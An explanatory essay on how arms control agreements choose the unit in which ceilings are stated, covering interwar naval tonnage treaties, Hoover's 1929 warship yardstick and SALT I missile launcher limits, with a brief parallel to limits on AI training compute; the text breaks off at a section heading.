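# Choosing the unit of account for arms ceilings

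## What a unit of account is and what a ceiling asks of it

Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that states may build, hold or deploy. Many use a ceiling, a promise by each party to keep no more than a stated amount of something. The unit of account is the quantity in which an agreement states its ceiling. Over the past century negotiators have used, or tried to use, warship tonnage, missile launchers, soldiers, nuclear warheads, tanks and uranium centrifuges as the unit. Since 2022 officials and AI companies have faced the same choice over limits on artificial intelligence.

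An arms ceiling needs a unit, because "no more than 1,000" restrains no one until the parties specify what they are counting. No one can count military power directly. Governments worry about the damage an opponent could do and how likely war is, but inspectors can count only things like hulls, silos and troops in barracks. Every unit is therefore a stand-in for what governments want to limit, and two units can rank the same pair of forces in opposite orders.

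Viscount Cecil met the problem in 1926, when he represented Britain on the Preparatory Commission, which the League of Nations had set up to prepare a disarmament conference. In his report to the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard, he listed "what is to be your unit of measurement" among the practical questions. Fleets seemed to him the simple case, because they could be reduced by cutting the number and size of the ships and the number and calibre of the guns. He considered armies harder because their equipment was more complicated and their troops varied so much in efficiency.

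The delegates at Geneva could not agree on what an armament was. According to TIME, some delegations gave the commission's military committee lists of "armaments" that included pigs, fogs, birth rates and ocean currents, and the committee settled on the formula "Armaments are armaments". The underlying dispute was serious. France held that the account had to include a nation's war potential, meaning its manpower and industry. Cecil replied that total war strength rests on population and resources, which no agreement can reduce, and that the limits should apply to the force ready to attack at once or at very short notice. In October, the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) carried word from Paris that the commission had endorsed the French view over British and American objections. Most later disputes about units also involve whether to count what a state has now or what it could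 soon have.

### Missiles and computers

Much of the later history concerns nuclear missiles. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel early in flight and then coasts to its target. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, and submarines carry submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires the missile. The warhead is the part that explodes. A missile may carry several, and a set of warheads that can each go to a different target is called a MIRV, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the stage that releases them and any decoys that a missile can send towards its target. It reflects a missile's potential more than a count of the warheads currently aboard does.

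Computing has a similar range of candidate units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and an AI model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An AI chip is a processor built to do very many of these operations in parallel, and its speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A chip running at a million billion FLOP/s for a full day would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A ceiling can therefore limit the number of chips or the amount of computation they do. The two ceilings bind differently, because a small stock of chips can do a great deal of computation if it runs for long enough.

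### Two forces, three units

In an invented example of two missile forces, Force A has 100 launchers, each holding a missile with 10 warheads and 8 tonnes of throw-weight. Force B has 200 launchers, each holding a missile with 3 warheads and 1 tonne of throw-weight. The ratio of A to B is 1 to 2 in launchers, 5 to 3 in warheads (1,000 against 600), and 4 to 1 in throw-weight (800 tonnes against 200).

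Now suppose the two sides agree on equality at the level of the side that has less and reach it by scrapping whole missiles with their launchers.

| Equal ceiling | Force A keeps | Force B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | 100 launchers, 1,000 warheads, 800 tonnes | 100 launchers, 300 warheads, 100 tonnes |
| 600 warheads | 60 launchers, 600 warheads, 480 tonnes | 200 launchers, 600 warheads, 200 tonnes |
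| 200 tonnes of throw-weight | 25 launchers, 250 warheads, 200 tonnes | 200 launchers, 600 warheads, 200 tonnes |

All three treaties are "equal". The launcher ceiling requires B to scrap half its force and A to scrap nothing, while the throw-weight ceiling requires A to scrap three quarters of its force and B to scrap nothing. A will therefore argue for launchers and B for throw-weight, and each can say it is asking for parity. Sherr, in *Strategic Offensive Nuclear Arms Control*, assumes as a baseline for any negotiation that each side tries to minimise limits on its own forces and maximise limits on the forces that threaten it.

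Even with equal percentage cuts, the parties have to choose a unit of account. If A and B each scrap half their missiles, all three ratios stay the same, but the parties must still write down what they have halved, and that unit then determines what each may build next.

### Five tests

Five questions help in judging any unit:

1. Does it track military worth?
2. Can both sides define it alike?
3. Can the other side check it?
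4. What can a party improve without breaching it?
5. Does it treat unlike forces fairly?

Military worth is the hardest of these. Even warheads vary enormously in yield. Brennan (1960), introducing a special issue of *Daedalus* on arms control, noted that weapons with yields as low as 55 tons of TNT had already been tested. He also cited a hypothetical attack on the United States by 263 bombs with a total yield of 1,446 megatons, or about 5.5 megatons each. A warhead count treats the average bomb in that attack as equal to the 55-ton weapon, though it is about 100,000 times more powerful.

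It is also not obvious that less of the unit is better. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted 2005), from the same issue, the economist Thomas Schelling thought the value of a measure was very unlikely to depend closely on whether it meant more weapons or fewer. He thought it depended on whether the measure reduced the advantage of striking first. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) applied this reasoning to a ceiling on missile numbers and found that worry about surprise attack could reverse the disarmer's usual preference for fewer missiles.

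Suppose each side has 200 missiles with one warhead apiece, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker who fires everything leaves the victim with about 100 missiles. If the ceiling is 400 and both sides build up to it, the same all-out attack leaves about 200. A victim who needs 100 surviving missiles to make retaliation credible therefore has no margin under the lower ceiling, but about 100 to spare under the higher one. Schelling continued to hold this view. Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes him asking, "If you were to limit something, what would you want to limit?" He answered that limits should encourage forces built for reliable retaliation, and he saw little reason to prefer small numbers for their own sake.

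Schelling's 1960 essay also bears on definition. He was interested in restraints that rivals keep without signing anything, such as the avoidance of nuclear weapons in limited wars. He argued that such limits have to be simple and obvious, and rest on differences of kind more than of degree, because each side must recognise the line from the other's behaviour. A written treaty can draw finer distinctions, though it needs many pages to do so. *SALT II* (1979), the second US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms, drew the line for ICBM launchers at missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres. That figure is arbitrary in a sense, but both sides could find it on a map, as the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union.

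Outside observers must also be able to count the unit. SALT I, the first set of US–Soviet limits, capped launchers in 1972 but did not count missiles or warheads. The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributes that choice in part to what each side could monitor. Monitoring does not have to be perfect, because, as Robert Bowie argued in the same *Daedalus* issue, inspection deters cheating if a party believes the odds of discovery are too high to make it worthwhile. Bowie added that the two superpowers would never value inspection equally. The Soviet Union could learn much about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while the United States had no comparable sources on Soviet forces and would press for units subject to inspection.

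A launcher ceiling leaves each side free to add warheads. In the earlier example of 400 missiles a side, suppose each side replaces the single warhead on every missile with ten MIRVs. Neither side has breached the ceiling, because neither has added a launcher. But an attacker can now aim ten warheads at every silo, and if each warhead has an even chance of destroying its target, fewer than one of the victim's 400 missiles survives on average. Something like this happened after 1972. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the later START negotiations, recounts that the 1972 agreement capped launchers but not MIRVs, so warheads multiplied while the number of targets stayed nearly fixed.

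Other units also leave gaps. In the invented example, A uses 800 kilograms of throw-weight for each warhead and B only about 330. If A learned to build as lightly as B, its 800 tonnes could carry about 2,400 warheads without breaching a throw-weight ceiling of 800 tonnes. B wants to count throw-weight because of this unused capacity. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to count it for more than a decade. Schelling observed more broadly that any careful choice of what to limit depends on an analysis of current technology, and that the analysis may be out of date by the time the parties sign.

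Most negotiations have stuck on how to treat unlike forces fairly. Bowie wrote that every nation has its own "mix" of men and weapons, so a limit on any one weapon affects each nation differently. He recalled that diplomats in the 1930s had spent enormous effort trying to equate different kinds of conventional weapon, without success. He thought that military experts tend to exaggerate how much a restriction hurts their own side and to discount how much it hurts the other, and that this caution blocks agreement more when less is known about how weapons compare. *Negotiating Primacy* cites American estimates that in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 per cent on submarines, while the United States had 24 per cent on ICBMs and 50 per cent on submarines. A ceiling on land-based missiles alone would therefore have fallen mainly on the Soviet Union.

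Money seems to offer a common measure for everything, and the League's experts considered limits on military budgets. The Spectator's *Armaments Bills* cited Belgian statistics showing that the United States spent about 26 billion Belgian francs on arms and Britain about 19 billion, but warned against relying on the comparison because the costs of men and material differed so widely between countries. Delegates at Geneva had always meant budget limits to compare one country's spending from year to year. A unit can work for tracking each party over time and still be useless for comparing one party with another. Others hoped to combine unlike weapons in a single weighted score. President Hoover devised an algebraic formula for warships, but TIME reported that the Preparatory Commission adjourned in 1929 without debating it. Schelling suggested bargaining over several measures at once, arguing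 that the biases in a large package would tend to cancel out.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose A and B can photograph each other's territory from space but have no inspectors on the ground. Launchers are easy to check, because each side can count the other's silos. But they are a poor measure of military worth, because B looks twice as strong as A by that count even though A has more warheads and four times the throw-weight. Warheads are a closer measure of the damage each side could do, but no photograph shows how many a missile in a closed silo carries. A could announce that it had cut each missile's load from ten warheads to six to reach the agreed 600, yet leave all 1,000 in place without B knowing.

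### Quantities made by rule

Negotiators have often avoided this problem with a counting rule, which fixes how much an object counts against a ceiling regardless of what it actually carries. A and B might agree to count every missile of A's type as ten warheads. B can then count A's silos and multiply by ten, without looking inside them.

The result is a different sort of quantity from the ones Cecil's colleagues argued over. Soldiers exist before any treaty does, so the parties only have to agree on whom to count, though even that takes some rules. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) sets its personnel ceilings in "average daily effectives", so two conscripts who each serve six months count the same as one man who serves all year. The figure is still based on real men, and a better census would make it more accurate.

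An accountable warhead is one that a counting rule assigns to a missile or bomber, whether or not it is aboard, so a census of actual warheads could not establish how many there are. START I, the US–Soviet reduction treaty of 1991, uses many such quantities. Under the articles reproduced in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a deployed missile and its launcher count as one unit, and each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" a missile. In the copy hosted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, the warhead ceilings, including an interim limit of 7,950, apply to warheads "attributed to" missiles and bombers.

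Throw-weight also needed a counting rule, because a missile can carry more to a near target than to a far one. For each new type of missile, the US State Department's *Throw-weight Protocol* requires the greatest throw-weight shown in flight tests to be at least the maximum the missile could, by calculation, deliver to 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres for a submarine-launched missile. The first seven test flights do not normally count, but they do if one of them exceeded every later flight's throw-weight by more than 20 per cent or 250 kilograms, whichever is less. This stops a party from testing a heavy load early and then flying lighter ones to lower the recorded throw-weight.

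Rules of this kind change the parties' incentives. If the treaty counts each of A's missiles as carrying ten warheads, A gains no room under the ceiling by loading only six. It may as well load all ten, unless the parties add a rule that gives credit for a lighter load and a way for B to verify it.

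## Warship tonnage, 1921–1936

The United States brought Britain, Japan, France and Italy to Washington in November 1921 to stop a race in battleship building. The five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922 that set ceilings in tons of displacement. A floating ship pushes aside its own weight in water, so its displacement equals its weight.

American officials had begun looking for a unit that summer. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, recounts that the Assistant Secretary of the Navy asked the General Board, senior officers who advised on naval policy, what constituted a "naval unit". Two weeks later the Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, asked the Board for a "yardstick". The Board took capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the ultimate measure of naval power, and proposed that Britain and the United States each build up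 to a million tons of them. Hughes kept the unit and roughly halved the amount. In his opening-day speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he explained that his naval experts had advised him that capital ship tonnage could fairly measure the relative strength of navies, provided that smaller ships stayed in proportion.

Counting hulls would have been simpler, but it would have treated the 20,000-ton *Delaware* as equal to the 32,600-ton *Maryland*. Weight roughly tracks what a designer can put into a ship, since guns, armour and engines all count towards it, but it does not reflect age. After some agreed replacements, the treaty left Britain with 558,950 tons of capital ships and the United States with 525,850. *Capital Ships*, a press cable sent from Washington in December 1921, gave similar figures and explained that they were accepted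 as equal in value because the British ships were less modern. Parity in tons therefore depended from the start on an informal allowance for age.

### Standard displacement

A ship gets lighter at sea as it burns fuel and the crew eat the stores. Any figure for displacement therefore assumes a load, and before 1922 navies did not all assume the same one. The British gave their ships' weight in "legend" tons, taken from the design papers.

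For new ships, the treaty replaced these conventions with standard displacement. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) defines this as the displacement of a complete ship with its engines installed and its full crew aboard. The figure includes guns, ammunition, equipment, food and fresh water for the crew, and all other stores and implements the ship would carry in war, but excludes fuel and reserve feed water, the fresh water used to top up the boilers. The ton is the long ton of 2,240 pounds. Powers that used metric tons had to convert, so France's *Bretagne*, at 23,500 metric tons, counted as about 23,130 long tons.

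The naval history website Naval Gazing points out in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) that no ship was ever in this condition. A warship with full magazines and empty tanks cannot go anywhere. The more obvious method was to weigh ships with some fraction, perhaps half or two thirds, of their fuel, water, ammunition and provisions aboard. The Americans objected because their ships had to be able to cross the Pacific.

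Suppose two navies each build a 35,000-ton battleship. One needs 5,000 tons of fuel to cross an ocean and the other needs 2,000 to operate in the Mediterranean. If fuel counts toward the limit, the first designer has 30,000 tons left for everything else and the second has 33,000. If it does not, both have 35,000. Reserve feed water raises the same difficulty, because a longer voyage uses more of it. Excluding fuel does not fully remove the ocean-going ship's disadvantage, because bigger tanks need a bigger hull and the hull's steel counts. Naval Gazing therefore judges that the American ship would still have been weaker than an Italian one of the same tonnage, though by much less than if fuel had counted.

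### The ceilings

| | Capital ships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also limited individual ships. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. Each power's total tonnage for capital ships was an exact multiple of the 35,000-ton limit: fifteen ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The treaty limited carriers to 27,000 tons and 8-inch guns, though each power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons.

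Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and accepted 60. In return, as Braisted describes, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval facilities west of Alaska, Hawaii and Panama. Tonnage did not account for bases, but they determined how much of a fleet could fight in the western Pacific, so the negotiators dealt with them in a separate article. The General Board similarly argued that equal tonnage with Britain would not mean equal sea power, because Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships fit for conversion to cruisers.

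Cruisers are smaller, faster warships that scout for the main fleet and protect or attack trade. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total, because Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted to allow. Navies soon began building up to the individual limit. TIME observed in 1927 that the rule had produced a new "super-cruiser". By then, according to Braisted, the British Empire was building thirteen large cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had laid down two of the eight that Congress had authorised. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, later called the design "an artificial type". He thought it sacrificed protection for speed and heavy guns.

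### Gaps in the definition

The amount of ammunition a ship is "intended" to carry in war depends on the navy making the decision. In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, a series of questions about this. The written answers in Hansard (1931) show how little the signatories knew about one another's methods. The Admiralty counted its usual number of rounds for each gun, but did not know whether other navies used the same number or the same weight per round. It included food and water for a period that experience had shown to be sufficient, but did not know what period others used. It allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, and other navies' allowance was "not known". It had no reason to suppose that any navy was leaving out miscellaneous war stores.

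Some of these gaps were small. At 320 pounds a head, a crew of 1,000 weighs about 143 tons, so a navy that allowed only 200 pounds would save 54 tons. Ammunition allowed larger savings. A 16-inch shell weighs roughly a ton, so a battleship with nine such guns would save about 180 tons by counting 80 rounds per gun instead of 100, excluding propellant. A reader commenting on Naval Gazing's article recalls that the United States reclassified half the ammunition storage in one class of cruisers as emergency reserves.

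The definition excluded feed water and included drinking water, but it did not mention water used for torpedo protection, which left another gap. Many large ships had compartments along the sides that the crew could fill with liquid to absorb the blast of a torpedo. In the same discussion, Naval Gazing describes keeping these compartments dry most of the time as a way to avoid counting the water.

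The treaty let ships already afloat keep the tonnage ratings their own navies had given them. The Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) lists 22 British capital ships at 580,450 tons. At a naval conference in Geneva in 1927, the British disclosed that these were legend tons. Braisted reports that the British battle fleet came to some 604,000 standard tons, which moved the ratio between the British, American and Japanese fleets from 5:5:3 towards 6:5:3. Britain had not broken the treaty; the negotiators had added together figures in different units.

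The treaty also allowed up to 3,000 tons of rebuilding on each existing ship for defence against aircraft and submarines. Navies could use it for thicker decks or for bulges, which are hollow structures along the hull that set off a torpedo before it reaches the hull itself. Existing ships kept their old tonnage ratings, so this added weight did not have to be counted. The United States was to keep 18 capital ships, and the full allowance for all of them would have been 54,000 tons, more than the tonnage of one and a half new battleships.

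The Americans were converting two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and could not make them effective at 33,000 tons, so they argued that the clause's rebuilding allowance applied to these ships too. According to Naval Gazing, the navy listed both at 33,000 tons for nearly their entire careers, although they displaced 36,000.

### Lighter ships and false figures

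A limit on weight gives designers a reason to save it. American builders of the first 10,000-ton cruisers welded joints that they would once have riveted and used aluminium where they could. They also left a wide margin for fear of exceeding the limit, and the ships came out even lighter than planned. The *Pensacola* displaced about 9,100 tons and the *Northampton* about 9,050. The unused weight could have gone into armour, which these ships badly lacked.

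Other navies exceeded the limit but reported tonnages within it. Italy declared its four *Zara*-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but each displaced more than 11,000. Japan declared the cruiser *Mogami* at 8,500 tons, but she displaced about 11,200 when finished, almost a third more. Naval Gazing considers her class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limit.

Other governments had trouble detecting excess weight. The treaty required each power to report a new ship's length, beam (width) and mean draft (the depth of hull below the waterline), all at standard displacement. Observers in a harbour could check the length and beam more easily than the draft. If a cruiser is 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, and its outline at the waterline fills about 70 per cent of that rectangle, settling one foot deeper displaces about 25,000 more cubic feet of sea. A ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet,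 so the extra foot represents about 720 tons. A ship that is 2,000 tons overweight therefore sits less than three feet too deep, and its owner can attribute that to fuel, which does not count. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30 per cent of excess weight by reporting a false draft, and that anything more would become increasingly obvious.

The number and rough size of ships could be checked under a tonnage ceiling, but the last few thousand tons of each ship were much harder to check. This was probably good enough for battleships, because no one could conceal an extra one, and Naval Gazing credits the treaty with stopping the race despite extensive Japanese cheating. But for cruisers under a 10,000-ton limit, an extra 2,000 tons could make the difference between a thinly armoured ship and a well-protected one.

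### Total tonnage or tonnage by category

When the League of Nations' Preparatory Commission took up navies in 1926, France and its European allies wanted a single tonnage limit for each state, which the state could divide among ship types as it chose. The British, American and Japanese delegates wanted a separate limit for each category of ship, as in the Washington treaty. The American adviser, Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, opposed the French plan because he thought it would destroy the Washington system.

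A single tonnage total lets each country fit its fleet to its own coasts and trade. Missile negotiators later called a similar right "freedom to mix". But a rival can use that freedom to concentrate on the type of ship its neighbours fear most. If France could have used its 175,000 tons of capital ships for submarines of 2,000 tons each, it could have built 87. Separate limits for each category prevent this, but countries have to negotiate each limit.

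Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva in 1927, without France and Italy, and failed to agree on cruiser limits. The Americans had few bases and wanted long-range ships of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. They proposed a single cruiser category, with a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. The British wanted many smaller ships to patrol their trade routes, and proposed dividing cruisers into two classes with a strict limit on the heavy one. They claimed a need for 70 or more cruisers, which by Jones's reckoning came to 600,000 tons. Any single ceiling would have constrained one side much more than the other. A low ceiling would have left Britain short of ships, while a high one would have forced the United States to build a great deal or accept inferiority.

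### The yardstick of 1929

President Hoover's formula for warships was meant to get round this by keeping tons as the unit but weighting them. Jones had suggested something similar to the State Department in February 1929, taking the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard and valuing lighter cruisers against it. Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, put the plan to the League's commission on 22 April. According to *In Friendly Spirit*, a press report of his speech, he still called categories the simplest and fairest method but offered a new one because other countries would not accept them. Gibson reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese delegate asked for time to study the plan. The search for a method then moved to direct talks between Washington and London.

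Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, wanted the yardstick to use displacement, guns and age. He set this out on 11 July in instructions to Charles Dawes, the ambassador in London (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, 1929). Stimson thought protection, speed and living conditions depended on these factors and needed no separate treatment, and he did not expect "a mathematical nicety". According to a later telegram to Dawes in the State Department records, once the two sides agreed on these principles, only the discounts for age and gun calibre would remain to settle.

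Those discounts turned out to be the whole difficulty. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, gives the formula that Jones recommended:

E = D × A × G

Here E is a ship's fighting value, D its displacement, A a factor for age and G a factor for gun calibre. The age factor started at 1.00 for a new ship and fell by 0.02 a year, so it would be 0.60 at the retirement age of twenty. Jones set G at 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. A ten-year-old cruiser of 7,000 tons with 6-inch guns would count as 7,000 × 0.80 × 0.96, or 5,376 tons.

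Jones's gun discount of only 4 per cent looks odd, given how badly he wanted 8-inch ships. He argued that crews could load 6-inch guns by hand and fire them faster, and that the guns were just as effective at normal battle ranges. Admiral William Pratt, who was more sympathetic to a deal, put the rates at nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. But a formula based on gunnery could not account for the larger ship's range and ability to survive far from a base, which were what the General Board valued in it.

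The Board disliked the whole idea. It told Stimson that a navy's strength depended on the tasks of its different ships and was not a sum of their separate values. If there had to be a formula, it preferred to leave guns out and use E = D × A, with

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

where n is the ship's age in years and K comes from a table. By Braisted's account the Board put a twenty-year-old cruiser at half its original value, which the formula gives when K is 972. With the same K a ten-year-old cruiser keeps 86 per cent of its value, against 80 per cent under Jones's rule. Two American formulas, written within six weeks of each other, therefore disagreed about how much an existing British cruiser was worth. The Board later pointed out that such factors were subjective. Jones and the Board also kept their values from the British, so the two governments never had a common yardstick at all.

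Hoover tried to force a decision at the White House on 11 September 1929. Ramsay MacDonald, the British Prime Minister, had lowered his requirement to 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, fifteen of them with 8-inch guns. Price describes how Hoover had the Board's secretary work out the American equivalent on the spot. Based on displacement and age, it was twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, the ten existing light cruisers of the *Omaha* class and five new 6-inch cruisers. Adding the gun factor reduced the number of new 6-inch cruisers to four and a half. Hoover took the result as the navy's definition of parity, but that afternoon the admirals told the Secretary of the Navy that they had agreed only that the arithmetic was correct. After a day of pressure, they accepted twenty-one, ten and five that evening.

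MacDonald would allow only eighteen American 8-inch cruisers because he worried that Japan would claim a fixed proportion of the American number. If the United States had 23, as the Board had first asked for, he reckoned that Japan would be entitled to sixteen, one more than Britain. No yardstick for comparing British and American ships could resolve that concern. When Stimson remarked on the yardstick's "futility" during the London conference the next winter, Jones replied that he had meant it only for specific programmes at a particular time.

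### The London treaty of 1930

The conference dropped the yardstick and divided the account more finely. The agreement of 22 April 1930, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, gave three of the powers these ceilings for the end of 1936:

| Tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
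| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited heavy cruisers by number as well as tonnage, allowing eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty. Splitting the account by ship type let the negotiators give Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Across all four categories, Japan had 367,050 tons against 526,200, or 69.8 per cent, almost exactly the share it had failed to get at Washington.

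The treaty allowed a party to transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the ceiling in the category that received it. The United States could therefore move up to 14,350 tons into light cruisers or 15,000 tons into destroyers. Each ton given up in one category added one ton to the other.

A separate rule for heavy cruisers applied only to the United States, which planned to finish fifteen of them, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935. For each of the remaining three it was allowed, it could choose to build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. Since each heavy cruiser accounted for 10,000 tons of the ceiling, the rule made one ton of heavy cruiser equivalent to 1.5166 tons of light cruiser.

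This is far from Jones's 0.96, and other figures in the treaty suggest where it came from. The two American cruiser ceilings add up to 323,500 tons and the British ones to 339,000, a gap of 15,500 tons, or 5,166⅔ for each of three ships. Adding the 10,000 tons that each ship would give up and dropping the fraction gives 15,166. If the United States took all three exchanges, it would have fifteen heavy cruisers, the same number as Britain, and 338,998 tons of cruisers in all, two tons short of the British total. The exchange rate thus brought the two totals together, and it could be calculated without estimating what an 8-inch gun could do.

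Earlier bargaining had implied quite different exchange rates between heavy and light cruisers. In September 1929 the two governments still disagreed about whether the United States should have three more 8-inch cruisers or "say four" with 6-inch guns, as Stimson put it in another telegram in the U.S. State Department records. In January 1930 the American delegation gave up three heavy cruisers in return for raising its allowance of new light ones from 35,000 to 70,000 tons.

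| Basis | Light-cruiser tons for one 10,000-ton heavy cruiser |
|---|---|
| Jones's gun factor, 1929 | about 10,400 |
| Three heavy for four light of 7,000 tons, September 1929 | about 9,300 |
| American delegation's plan, January 1930 | about 11,700 |
| London treaty, April 1930 | 15,166 |

The exchange rate rose by more than half in seven months while the guns stayed the same. The bargains covered different ships, and the last rate applied to only three of them, so these are not market rates in any strict sense. But they suggest that governments can agree on an exchange between unlike weapons when it is narrow and settles a particular dispute, even if they cannot agree on how to value the weapons in general.

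Submarines needed their own definition of standard displacement because they take in water to dive. The treaty used a submarine's weight on the surface, excluding water in the parts of the structure open to the sea. It left out fuel, as for other ships, and also lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water of any kind. A submarine ton was therefore slightly different from a destroyer ton, but this did little harm because countries could not transfer tonnage between the two categories.

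The negotiators also broadened the 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier, which covered only ships above 10,000 tons. Smaller carriers would have been exempt from the carrier ceiling, so the new definition applied to carriers of any displacement. The negotiators also set a new, lower threshold by exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less from all limitation.

The last treaty in the series, signed in London in 1936, dropped limits on total tonnage. Japan and Italy were not parties. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* keeps the two definitions of standard displacement but uses them only to limit individual ships: 35,000 tons for a capital ship, 23,000 for a carrier and 2,000 for a submarine. Britain, France and the United States could build any number of ships if they gave one another each ship's particulars at least four months before laying the keel.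 They also agreed to build no cruisers above 8,000 tons and no capital ships below 17,500 until 1943, with an escape clause for the cruisers. The 1922 limit had led every navy to build cruisers of 10,000 tons, and the new rule was meant to prevent the building of ships near that size.

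## Missile launchers in SALT I and SALT II, 1969–1979

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. They signed the five-year *Interim Agreement* (1972), their first limits on offensive missiles, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Neither side could start building fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972, and each accepted a ceiling on submarine tubes. The text gives no number for the land-based launchers because it only stopped new construction. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the limits on these launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

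| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Total at the starting level | 1,710 | 2,358 |

To go above its starting level in submarine launch tubes, a party had to retire an equal number of old launchers. The United States could reach 710 tubes by giving up 54 older ICBM launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), which would have kept its total at 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union could add 210 tubes on the same terms. The negotiators thus let each party trade one silo for one tube, whatever missile each held.

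The two governments disagreed about whose submarine launch tubes to count. The Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, said that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines, and that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union could too. The American delegate rejected this.

### Why the negotiators chose launchers

Satellites could count launchers but not warheads, and *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) recounts that the Soviet Union had ruled out on-site inspection in 1970. Missiles would have been harder to count than launchers, since a state can keep spares in a warehouse.

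Counting launchers also suited American plans, because the United States had built no additional launchers since 1967 but was fitting its existing missiles with MIRVs. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972), a transcription of White House briefing notes held by the National Security Archive, argued that the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting American work on MIRVs or a new submarine. It estimated that without the agreement the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, compared with the 62 the agreement allowed.

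The larger Soviet total needed defending in the United States. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* explained that President Nixon had accepted it because the United States had more accurate missiles and more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not count. Time estimated that the Soviet Union needed three of its huge SS-9 missiles to hit as many targets as one American Minuteman III, which carried three warheads.

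### More warheads on the same launchers

The Soviet Union had no MIRVs in 1972, so its 2,358 permitted launchers could hold at most 2,358 separately aimed warheads. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, so its 1,710 launchers already held more than 1,710 warheads.

According to launcher counts that the two governments agreed for November 1978, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States still had 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 submarine tubes, but 1,046 of these 1,710 launchers now held MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union had used its right to exchange old launchers for submarine tubes and had 1,398 land-based launchers and 950 tubes. Of these 2,348 launchers, 704 held MIRVed missiles.

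A rough warhead total follows from the number each type of missile carried. The 550 Minuteman IIIs had three warheads each, or 1,650. The 496 Poseidon submarine missiles carried 4,960 at a more usual load of ten, though they had flown with as many as fourteen. Counting one warhead for each remaining launcher, the American total is about 7,300, more than four per launcher. The Soviet total is less certain because the agreed data do not divide the 576 MIRVed land-based missiles by type. At six warheads for each of these, seven for each of the 128 MIRVed submarine missiles and one for each remaining launcher, it is about 6,000. That is probably too high, since some of the MIRVed missiles carried fewer. It is about two and a half times the most the Soviet Union could have had in 1972, on ten fewer launchers.

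The two arsenals grew by 12,000 warheads in the decade after the 1972 agreement, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. The agreement also left out cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. The United States announced a strategic cruise missile for submarines in 1972, according to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*.

### Four ceilings, one inside another

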